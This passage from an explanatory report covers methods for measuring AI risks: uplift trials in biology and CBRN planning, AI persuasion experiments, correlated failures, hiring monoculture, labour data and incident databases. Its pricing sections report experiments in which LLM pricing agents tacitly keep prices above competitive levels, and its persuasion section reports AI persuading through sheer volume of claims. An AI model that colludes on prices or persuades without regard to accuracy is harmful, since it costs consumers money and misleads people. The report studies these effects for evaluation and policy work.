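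Researchers then choose at random which participants get the model. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated or skilled ones might pick the model, and they would do better even without it. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in traits that nobody measured. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance would likely produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the model.

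The comparison group should have whatever people would use without the model, which usually means the internet. A group with only a textbook would make the model look more useful than it is. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such trials, and heard that practice varies widely. Some comparison groups get a basic search engine, while others get human experts or other software. The choice is becoming harder as ordinary tools gain AI features.

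The task has to resemble the real activity without being dangerous or illegal. An assessor has to be able to check the outcome, such as whether a participant retrieved a file from a practice network, and should not know which group produced the work. Participants always know whether they have an AI model, so those who expect it to help may try harder.

In the main analysis, researchers normally count all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who drop out. If the weakest members of the AI group quit and the researchers excluded them, the group's success rate would rise even if the model had helped nobody.

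### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) followed this design in what it describes as the largest and longest trial of novices doing complex biological work in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

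The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group, so the AI group did not start with an advantage in that skill.

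The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of the 77 people completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

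The other results slightly favoured the AI group. It had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could still explain it. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate in 21 of them.

Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely reading is a modest benefit, but the interval includes no benefit. An analysis chosen after seeing the data also deserves less confidence than one registered in advance.

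The participants' chat records and questionnaires help explain why strong benchmark scores did not lead to more success. For one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text. Participants who used AI more heavily were no more successful at growing cells.

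### Why the null result is weak evidence of safety

A reader might conclude from 5.2% and 6.6% that the models did not help novices make a virus. The trial was too small to support that conclusion. A trial's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. The approximate number of people needed in each group is:

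*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. If AI doubled the success rate from 6% to 12%, the formula would give 7.84 × 0.162 ÷ 0.0036, or about 353 people in each group, but the trial had only 77 in one group and 76 in the other.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
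|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | about 66 |
| 6% | 12% | about 350 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

The first row shows the rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial, so its size was reasonable at the time. The tasks were much harder than they and their advisers expected. They used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and reduces the number needed in the second row to about 280. They calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

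The result does make very large effects unlikely. For the core tasks, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a doubling but not with a tenfold increase. The AI group's low success rate is also somewhat reassuring, especially as participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But with only 77 people in that group, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. Determined attackers could also take longer than eight weeks, and their chance of success matters more for a risk model than an average student's.

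Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because AI tools and people's skill in using them have improved since. As of early October 2026, no comparable laboratory trial with newer models seems to be public.

### Trials with written tasks

Trials are easier to run when participants only have to produce an answer or a plan. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger effect than the laboratory trial. Novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also did better than experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with an expert comparison.

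The two results are compatible because a person can find the right answer on a screen and still fail at the laboratory work. The gap between 4.16 and 1.4 does not show how much harder the physical work is, because one figure compares accuracy on questions and the other compares completed tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against such direct comparisons and suggests measuring five things separately: finding information, planning, solving problems, carrying out the physical work and recovering from failure.

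Zhang also found that the models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. The novices may have lost some of the benefit by asking poor questions or changing answers that were already right. A test of the model alone would then overstate what novices can do with it today, but it might indicate what they could do with more practice. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish separate scores for people alone, AI alone and people with AI, so that readers can see this difference.

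In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied written plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon, which develops its own models, and others came from the consultancy Nemesys Insights. They recruited people with a little relevant education and asked them to play fictional attackers. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

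One group planned with the model from the start and another planned without it. A third group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. The researchers could therefore estimate separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. The estimate for revision is less certain because no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra day of work.

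Plans written with the model sometimes received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological domain. An assessor who judged only the quality of the text might have raised an alarm in the other domains too. These results come from written plans produced before the model's release, and the laboratory trial suggests that much can go wrong when people carry out a plan.

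### An experiment on persuasion

A model can also influence people directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments involving 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a person who argued for the proposal, and then rated their agreement again. Some participants chatted with an AI system about a neutral subject instead, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened without persuasion.

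The best of the human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, and they chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group shifted agreement compared with the neutral chat, and how much larger the AI systems' shift was, both in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI's lead |
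|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent eight hours practising against the AI that beat them and studying what it would have said in their place. The AI's lead over them was measured only in the second experiment, so it is not exactly comparable with the other rows.

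The fourth experiment measured an action that cost participants money as well as a stated opinion. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI system increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume and speed. A text benchmark in which a panel rated the quality of a model's persuasive messages would probably have missed this. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved, and the number of accurate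 claims predicted it less well.

A benchmark also could not have shown how long the effect lasts. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the researchers offered participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, the effect on donations had also disappeared. Someone who saw only the first results would overestimate the lasting influence of a single conversation.

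The participants had volunteered for a paid study and stayed in conversation for a median of about 14 minutes, whereas voters can close an unwanted message. The experiments are strong evidence that AI can out-persuade skilled people in written conversation once someone is willing to engage, but they don't show how many people a campaign could get to engage.

### What interviews and field studies add

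A trial can show that a model changes what people do without showing why. In the triage example, a researcher who watched the waiting room for a few weeks could notice that the nurses had stopped rechecking patients, and interviews could reveal that they mistakenly believed the ranking updated itself. The hospital could then correct that belief. If it had only measured a rise in missed cases, it would have known that something was wrong but not why.

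Reliance on AI is particularly hard to study in a short experiment because habits take time to form. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI's effects on people need to cover sustained interactions and different kinds of user, and should ultimately relate a model's behaviour to validated human outcomes.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) note in *Studying People to Study AI* that computer scientists developed explanations of AI outputs assuming that these explanations would improve people's decisions. Only later studies with users revealed the kind of overreliance that Ahmed and colleagues describe among clinicians, because even a technically sound explanation can cause it.

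Interviews are better for finding out what people believed and tried than for measuring how large an effect was. In the persuasion experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05), so asking users whether a model had misled them would have revealed very little. In the laboratory trial, the internet group became more convinced over time that AI would have helped them, while the group that had AI became less convinced that it did.

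Some researchers would put description before measurement. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, after a test run with volunteers, that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests do not make sense for uplift studies. It recommends describing in detail how AI changes people's behaviour, because regulators and designers do not currently need a single go or no-go answer. This argument is persuasive for designing safeguards, and a few careful observations may be worth more than a trial with a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling. But the premise does not always hold. Gupta and colleagues' results informed decisions about mitigations and deployment, and a developer that has promised to act when uplift becomes "material" needs to estimate its size.

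### What researchers accept as evidence

Disagreements like this one are partly between disciplines. Bo and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers in AI safety and ethics and surveyed 93, of whom 32 were technical researchers, 26 studied AI's social effects, 25 worked in governance and 10 in philosophy or ethics. For each of several kinds of research with people, survey respondents rated how often they did it and how much they would want to include it in their work. In every discipline, the second rating was higher for every kind of research.

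The respondents also rated methods for studying four risks: loss of programming skills, decline of minority languages, biased decisions and human extinction. Some methods involved people, such as tracking employees' programming performance over time, and others did not, such as automated benchmarks. For serious risks that already exist, researchers who study social effects rated the methods involving people 0.74 points more useful than the others on a five-point scale. Technical researchers also preferred these methods, but by 0.32 points less.

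Even with this difference, technical researchers still preferred human methods by about 0.4 points on average. The preference weakened by a further 0.33 points for future risks, so it would be close to zero for a serious future risk such as extinction. That is understandable, because nobody can observe how people behave in a catastrophe that has not happened. But researchers can still study earlier parts of the pathway to one, for example by interviewing teams whose AI systems have already behaved in worrying ways.

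Technical researchers also collaborated less with other disciplines. In the interviews, one of them suggested that people might see qualitative evidence as easier to manipulate than numbers. A researcher on social effects complained that colleagues dismiss a study of ten people because of its size. Both have a point. Ten interviews cannot show how common a problem is, but even one may show that a problem exists and how it arises.

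Some of the barriers are practical. Respondents rated lack of time as the greatest obstacle, followed by lack of money and lack of participants. One interviewee had to abandon a fully planned study of how people interact with AI because it would have cost $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Each figure comes from one person, but a difference that large would give young researchers a strong reason to choose benchmarks.

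Bo and colleagues warn that requiring human studies without improving them could lead to "human-washing", their term for including people superficially to make research look valid. For example, a developer might ask twenty employees to try a model for an hour and then report that human testing found no problem. The employees would know more about AI than most users do, an hour would be too short for habits to form, and twenty people would be too few to reveal an uncommon harm. The report could still reassure a regulator who did not ask how the test was run.

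The survey cannot show what the whole field thinks. Participation was voluntary, and Bo and colleagues, who all do research with people themselves, recruited mainly from one conference and their own networks. They suspect that researchers who oppose such methods are underrepresented. The survey may therefore overstate agreement that human research is valuable, and the true gap between technical researchers and others may be wider than 0.32 points.

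### Whether trials can keep up with the technology

Even researchers who value trials have doubts about their quality. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed described nine kinds of problem and proposed nine kinds of remedy. Some problems are familiar from medicine, such as volunteers who differ from the people of interest. Others are worse with AI. A patient in a drug trial's comparison group usually can't buy the new drug, but a student told to use only a search engine can open a chatbot at home.

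Such cheating makes a real effect harder to detect. Suppose a model raises success from 6% to 12%, but a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses it. That group's success rate rises to 7.2%, the difference shrinks to 4.8 points, and the number of people needed in each group grows from about 350 to almost 590. Researchers can lock down devices, separate the groups and offer amnesty to participants who admit to cheating. These measures seem to have worked reasonably well in the laboratory trial, where the researchers supplied restricted laptops and only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI. They would be much harder to enforce in a workplace.

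The model can also change during a trial. One interviewee said that a model began refusing more requests partway through a project, and the researchers could no longer use the earlier version. In the laboratory trial, the AI group gained access to two newer models in the last weeks, so the result reflects a changing set of tools. Developers could solve this by keeping a fixed version available to researchers, although that version would be out of date sooner.

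The time required is a harder problem. A laboratory trial with 350 people in each group, each attending 39 four-hour sessions, would take about 109,000 hours of participants' time. Several teams could share the work if they used the same tasks, as some of the interviewees suggest. Five trials the size of Hong and colleagues' would together include more than 700 people. However, the trials would have to use similar models and participants, or the combined result would average over different effects.

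Trials can be smaller when the expected effect is large and the outcome is measured in more detail than success or failure. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a randomised study in which five people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, working by hand or with AI agents. The agents provided a statistically significant benefit, including faster completion. With so few participants, the researchers could not tell whether the benefit varied between fields. The participants also knew when they had AI, so the researchers published detailed logs of the sessions for others to check.

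Trials may still be too slow. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, but its results appeared in February 2026, when newer AI tools for biology were already available. If novices gained a dangerous ability from last year's model, this year's will probably help them at least as much unless its safeguards are stronger, but a finding that they gained nothing may no longer hold. A developer that relies on a null result should therefore say which models the result covers and what improvement would require a new trial.

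*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a compromise in which developers use benchmarks as a quick substitute for measuring uplift and reserve trials for the highest-priority scenarios. This would save a lot of time, but it is useful only if benchmark scores predict the results of trials with people. The laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that they do, since models that did very well on biology benchmarks gave novices modest help at most. Researchers could also use each new trial to check how well benchmarks predict its results, much as Murray and colleagues want to test their own predictions.

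Better standards would address some of the remaining faults, though they can't make a trial faster or cheaper. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Paskov and colleagues set out 33 guidelines, drawing on medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. They note that protecting one kind of validity often weakens another. For instance, holding a trial in a locked room prevents cheating but makes it less like the conditions in which most people use AI. They conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs, because no single trial can settle whether a system is safe.

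## Measuring effects across many users and institutions

Trials that study people one at a time and capability evaluations both miss harms that appear only when many people or institutions use AI at once. Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system to assign beds, and each system has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. The systems could fail independently, or they could all run on one model that fails everywhere at the same time. A tester who studied only one hospital would measure a 1% failure rate in both cases.

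| | Ten independent systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one hospital fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that three or more fail | 0.011% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10^20 | 1% |

Correlated failure is the failure of many users or institutions at once because they depend on the same thing. For example, ten neighbouring hospitals might each use an AI system that fails on 1% of days, and be able to absorb diverted patients when one or two systems are down, but not when three are. If the systems failed independently, the region would be overwhelmed about once in 24 years. If all ten hospitals relied on the same model and lost it at the same time, this would happen about every 100 days.

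Real hospitals fall between these cases, because they also have local problems such as power cuts. Even if the shared model causes only half of each hospital's failures, the chance of all ten failing on the same day is about 0.5%. To estimate the share of failures the model causes, an assessor needs records from many hospitals that give the date and cause of each failure, and no single hospital has those.

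### How failures spread through a network

The ten hospitals fail together without affecting one another, whereas in contagion one failure causes the next. Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, and the ecologist Robert May compared banks to species in a food web in *Systemic Risk in Banking Ecosystems* (2011). In the kind of model they describe, each bank has loans to other banks, other assets, deposits and some capital, which absorbs losses. A bank fails when its losses exceed its capital, and the banks that lent to it then take losses.

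Suppose a failed bank owes $5 billion and every other bank has $2 billion of capital. A single lender would lose $5 billion and fail, whereas five equal lenders would lose $1 billion each and survive. If each had only $0.8 billion of capital, all five would fail. More links between institutions can therefore contain a shock or spread it, depending on how much loss each can absorb.

Haldane and May also warned that banks that all diversify in the same way look safer individually but can fail together. An AI model that many institutions rely on could have the same effect.

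To build such a network for AI, an assessor would need to know which institutions use which model, who depends on those institutions, and how long each could work without the model. Banking supervisors can require banks to report how much they lend to one another. No equivalent data exist for AI, and a hospital may buy scheduling software without knowing which company's model it uses.

Financial authorities have started to collect some of this information. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that many firms could come to depend on a few AI providers, and that similar models could lead them to take similar positions in markets. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national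 authorities, reported that most of them were at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked comparable data.

Since January 2025, the EU has required financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. In November 2025, its supervisors named the first suppliers they considered critical to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The registers show who buys from whom, which is enough to map the network. They give less evidence about whether a bank could switch suppliers within a day, and the results of a contagion model are very sensitive to that.

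### When competitors rely on the same algorithm

Sharing a model can also cause harm when the model works as intended. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or an algorithm that one vendor sells to both. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, but it gives every firm that uses it the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

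Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that adopting a more accurate hiring algorithm can leave two competing firms both worse off. Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but they would hire better people overall if neither used it. The proof requires that two equally accurate but independent rankings are more useful than one ranking used twice, and that a firm choosing second does better when its rival is less accurate.

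An invented example with one outstanding candidate and two ordinary ones illustrates the effect. A firm's recruiters rank the outstanding candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% of the time and third 25% of the time. The algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and third 20% of the time.

| | Firm A hires her | Firm B hires her | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
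| Both use recruiters | 40.6% | 40.6% | 81.3% |
| Only Firm A uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 37.5% | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 40% | 80% |

In a hypothetical case, two firms each hire one person, and an algorithm ranks candidates more accurately than either firm's recruiters. Firm A gains by switching to the algorithm, and Firm B then recovers some of its loss by switching too, but both end up slightly worse off than when they both used recruiters. If the algorithm mistakenly ranks a strong candidate third, neither firm hires her, whereas two sets of recruiters often make different mistakes, so one firm might still hire her. A test of the algorithm alone would show only that it ranks candidates better than the recruiters do.

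The loss in this example is small, and two later papers suggest that small losses may be common. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that if firms choose rationally whether to adopt the shared technology, the loss of overall welfare can only be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models, but leaves open whether the same holds in other models of monoculture.

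A shared system can do better than separate ones if it combines several independent estimates. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* reports simulations in which a shared combination of algorithms performed best, separate algorithms were a close second, and a single shared algorithm was further behind. An assessor should therefore count both the firms that use a shared system and the independent sources of information it uses.

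These results concern the average quality of hires, and an individual applicant can still lose a great deal. If five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, a good applicant has a 0.03% chance of rejection by all five. If all five use the same algorithm, the chance is 20%. To measure how often employers all reject the same applicant, researchers would need to follow applicants across employers and know which algorithm each employer used.

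### Experiments with pricing agents

Companies have also begun to let AI systems set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) simulated a market with two sellers, each of which delegated its pricing to a separate AI agent. In each of 300 periods, the agents set prices after seeing up to 100 periods of past prices and their own sales and profits. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

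The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, using GPT-4. Both sets produced prices above the competitive level. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that a seller who undercuts its competitor usually sells more. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79. It would have been 1.47 under competition and 1.92 if a single company had controlled both sellers.

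Testing one agent alone would have missed the problem. In a market without a competitor, GPT-4 found a nearly optimal price within 100 periods in all three runs, which is what an honest seller would want. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, it said no.

Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' written plans mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted the simulation at earlier points and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. It set lower prices when the sentence encouraged undercutting. The experiment gives causal evidence about why prices stayed high, which would be hard to obtain from human managers.

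Economic theory explains why such concerns can keep prices up. Suppose each seller earns $10 per period while both charge a high price. A seller who undercuts earns $15 once, but the other then cuts its price for good and both earn $6 from then on. If *d* is the value today of a dollar earned next period, keeping the price high pays when:

*10 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 15 + 6d ÷ (1 − d)*

This holds when *d* is at least 5/9, or about 0.56. A less patient seller would undercut, so two sellers with different levels of patience should find it harder to keep prices high.

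In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source model. They set each agent's patience through its instructions and varied its access to price data and the type and number of its competitors.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
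| One agent with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one older learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |

Differences between sellers usually lowered prices, but a difference in model size had little effect on them because the smaller model followed the larger one's pricing. Fish and colleagues had also paired agents with different instructions, and prices still stayed above the competitive level. A regulator therefore can't assume a market is competitive just because its sellers use different models or instructions.

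The way a seller sets up its AI pricing agent can affect prices as much as the underlying model does. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where two sellers offer identical products and the cheaper one wins all the customers. Older pricing algorithms usually bring prices close to cost in such a market, though some need millions of periods to do so. AI agents kept prices high if they chose a new price every period and saw their rival's full price history. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents instead updated their pricing plan every 25 periods from a summary of past results. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine how a seller deploys an agent, as well as the agent's instructions and underlying model.

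These markets are much simpler than real ones, and Keppo and colleagues say that companies began using such agents too recently for much public data to exist. The closest field evidence they cite is a study of older pricing algorithms by Assad and colleagues, who found that margins rose only when all local competitors had adopted algorithmic pricing. This supports the idea that the effect depends on the whole market, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of how much a modern AI agent would raise prices.

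### Testing simulations against data

Agent-based simulation applies the same approach to larger groups. A modeller gives each simulated person or company rules for reacting to the others, runs the simulation many times and records the overall result. Agent-based simulation suits systems in which small differences between individuals can have large effects.

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter used rioters to describe a simple case that also applies to 100 investors who take advice from AI systems. One investor sells whatever happens, another sells once one person has sold, a third once two have sold, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. All 100 end up selling. If the second investor waits for two sales instead of one, only the first investor sells. The group's average willingness to sell has barely changed, so a survey of individual attitudes would probably not reveal the difference.

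The example also illustrates the main objection to simulations, that their results reflect the modeller's assumptions. A modeller who expects a crash can choose rules that produce one. Bichler and colleagues likewise found that whether prices stayed high depended largely on how the agents were set up. A simulation can show that a harm is possible under stated conditions, but other evidence is needed to establish whether those conditions hold.

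Modellers can test a simulation by checking that its agents solve problems with known answers. Keppo and colleagues did this before their main experiment, and their agents' prices came within 5% of the theoretical values in simple markets. Modellers can also set the simulation's rules using one kind of data, such as individual households' spending, and see whether the simulation reproduces patterns it was not fitted to, such as the size and frequency of recessions.

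A stricter test is to forecast data that was not used to build the simulation. Poledna, Miess and colleagues did this in *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (2023), using a simulation of the Austrian economy with millions of people and companies, built from national accounts, census data and business records. Its forecasts were competitive with those of standard economic models. This is good evidence that agent-based models can do more than reproduce their assumptions, but Austria has decades of economic statistics. There is almost no historical data for testing simulations of thousands of interacting AI agents, so for now they are more useful for finding dangerous conditions than for estimating how often those conditions occur.

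### Young workers and the problem of cause

Labour statistics record what happened to millions of real people, but many things besides AI changed over the same period. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, then compared employment in the more and less exposed occupations.

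They found no widespread job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, these young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives about 0.81, hence the 19% gap. Nearly half of that gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations rather than job losses in the more exposed ones.

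Critics proposed other causes. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, point out that the jobs most exposed to AI are often jobs people can do from home. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The falling share of early-career hires is more closely linked to remote and hybrid work than to AI adoption, according to the University of Warwick's announcement (*New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*).

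When AI-exposed jobs are also more likely to be remote, researchers can mistake the effect of remote work for an effect of AI. Suppose remote work reduces junior hiring by 10% and AI has no effect. If 80% of AI-exposed jobs and 20% of other jobs are remote, junior hiring falls by 8% in exposed jobs and by 2% in the others. A researcher who ignored remote work would attribute the gap of six percentage points to AI. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing exposed and unexposed jobs that are equally remote, but the more closely exposure and remote work overlap, the fewer useful comparisons they can make.

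The timing partly supports Lambert and Schindler. According to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, in the newsletter Forked Lightning, the relative decline in junior hiring in their data began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. Generative AI is therefore unlikely to have started the decline, though it could have added to it later.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained after they controlled for remote work, partly using data from Lambert and Schindler. The gap also widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them, a pattern one would not expect from remote work alone. However, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records.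 They describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

The two studies measure different things, so their results don't directly conflict. One measures the number of young people employed, and the other measures the share of new hires who are early in their careers. Remote work could have started the decline and AI could have deepened it. The evidence does not yet establish how much each contributed, so an assessor should not count the whole 19% as harm from AI in a risk model.

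Comparing companies that adopt AI with companies that don't can also mislead. If an adopter grows from 100 to 110 workers by taking customers from a rival that shrinks from 100 to 80, AI appears to increase employment, even though total employment has fallen from 200 to 190. Researchers need data on the whole market to detect this.

### What incident databases can and cannot count

Incident monitoring starts from harm that someone has already noticed. The AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor described in a 2020 paper, follows the example of aviation, where investigators record accidents so that others can avoid repeating them. The database then held more than 1,000 reports, mostly from the news media. Several reports can describe the same incident, so the number of reports partly reflects press attention.

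The number of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how much people use AI. If reported incidents double while use triples, the reported rate per use falls by a third, although total harm may still rise. Companies also have reasons not to disclose failures, and victims may not know that an AI system was involved.

Researchers can compare two incident databases to estimate how many incidents appear in neither. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. If one database has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 40 appear in both, the estimated total is 100 × 80 ÷ 40, or 200. Together the databases contain 140, so about 60 are missing from both. The calculation assumes that incidents enter the two databases independently. If both databases relied on the same newspapers, they would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low.

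Incident records are good for finding correlated failures if they include the time, the model and its version. Forty hospitals might each report a minor fault on the same afternoon, and only someone who sees all the reports would notice that the hospitals share a supplier. Incident records are less useful for slow harms, which rarely produce an incident. For example, a shopper who pays 7% more because two pricing agents avoided a price war has nothing unusual to report.

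### Whether one model can be responsible

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of particular models, but many society-wide harms have no single source. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* lists unclear attribution of responsibility as one source of systemic risk. Ahmed and colleagues add that errors become hard to trace when AI agents pass outputs to one another.

A common test of responsibility is whether the harm would have happened without the model. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, two patient agents raised prices by 22%, but the increase was only 2% when one of them faced an older algorithm that had stopped learning. By this test, each agent is responsible for 20 of the 22 percentage points, so their shares add up to 40, more than the whole increase. Regulators could divide the 22 points equally, but they would be applying a convention about fairness rather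 than measuring each agent's effect.

The test can also assign too little responsibility to each provider. If a company withdrew its model and all its customers switched to a similar one, prices might not change, and the company could argue that its model made no difference. Every other provider could make the same argument. The outcome also depends on the seller who chooses the agent's instructions and the platform that shows the agent rivals' prices, and the provider may control neither.

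The Act also leaves a gap by focusing on the most advanced models. Keppo and colleagues found nearly the same price increase when they replaced one of their agents with a smaller model, and neither setup used a model close to the frontier. A small model used by thousands of shops could therefore raise prices without the high-impact capabilities that the legal definition requires.

It is easier to attribute effects to a model when they have a clear start date. If a provider releases an update to half of its customers a week before the rest, and failures rise only in the first group, the update is the likely cause. This comparison requires usage logs, which providers have but outside researchers usually don't. Providers can also run the same simulated market with each new model, as Fish and colleagues did with GPT-5.2, to test whether the new model is more likely to keep prices high. This would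 measure the model's tendency in that setting, but not how much it contributes to harm in the real economy.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* concludes that providers should bear responsibility for potential costs to society. It is reasonable to ask them to measure their own models' tendencies and share data on use, but a provider that sees only its own customers can't measure the combined effect of all providers' models. If 20 providers' models each added 0.5% to consumer prices, every provider might judge its own effect too small to matter, while shoppers paid 10% more. Measuring the combined effect would require a public body with the power to collect data from all 20.

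## Combining the evidence and testing the result

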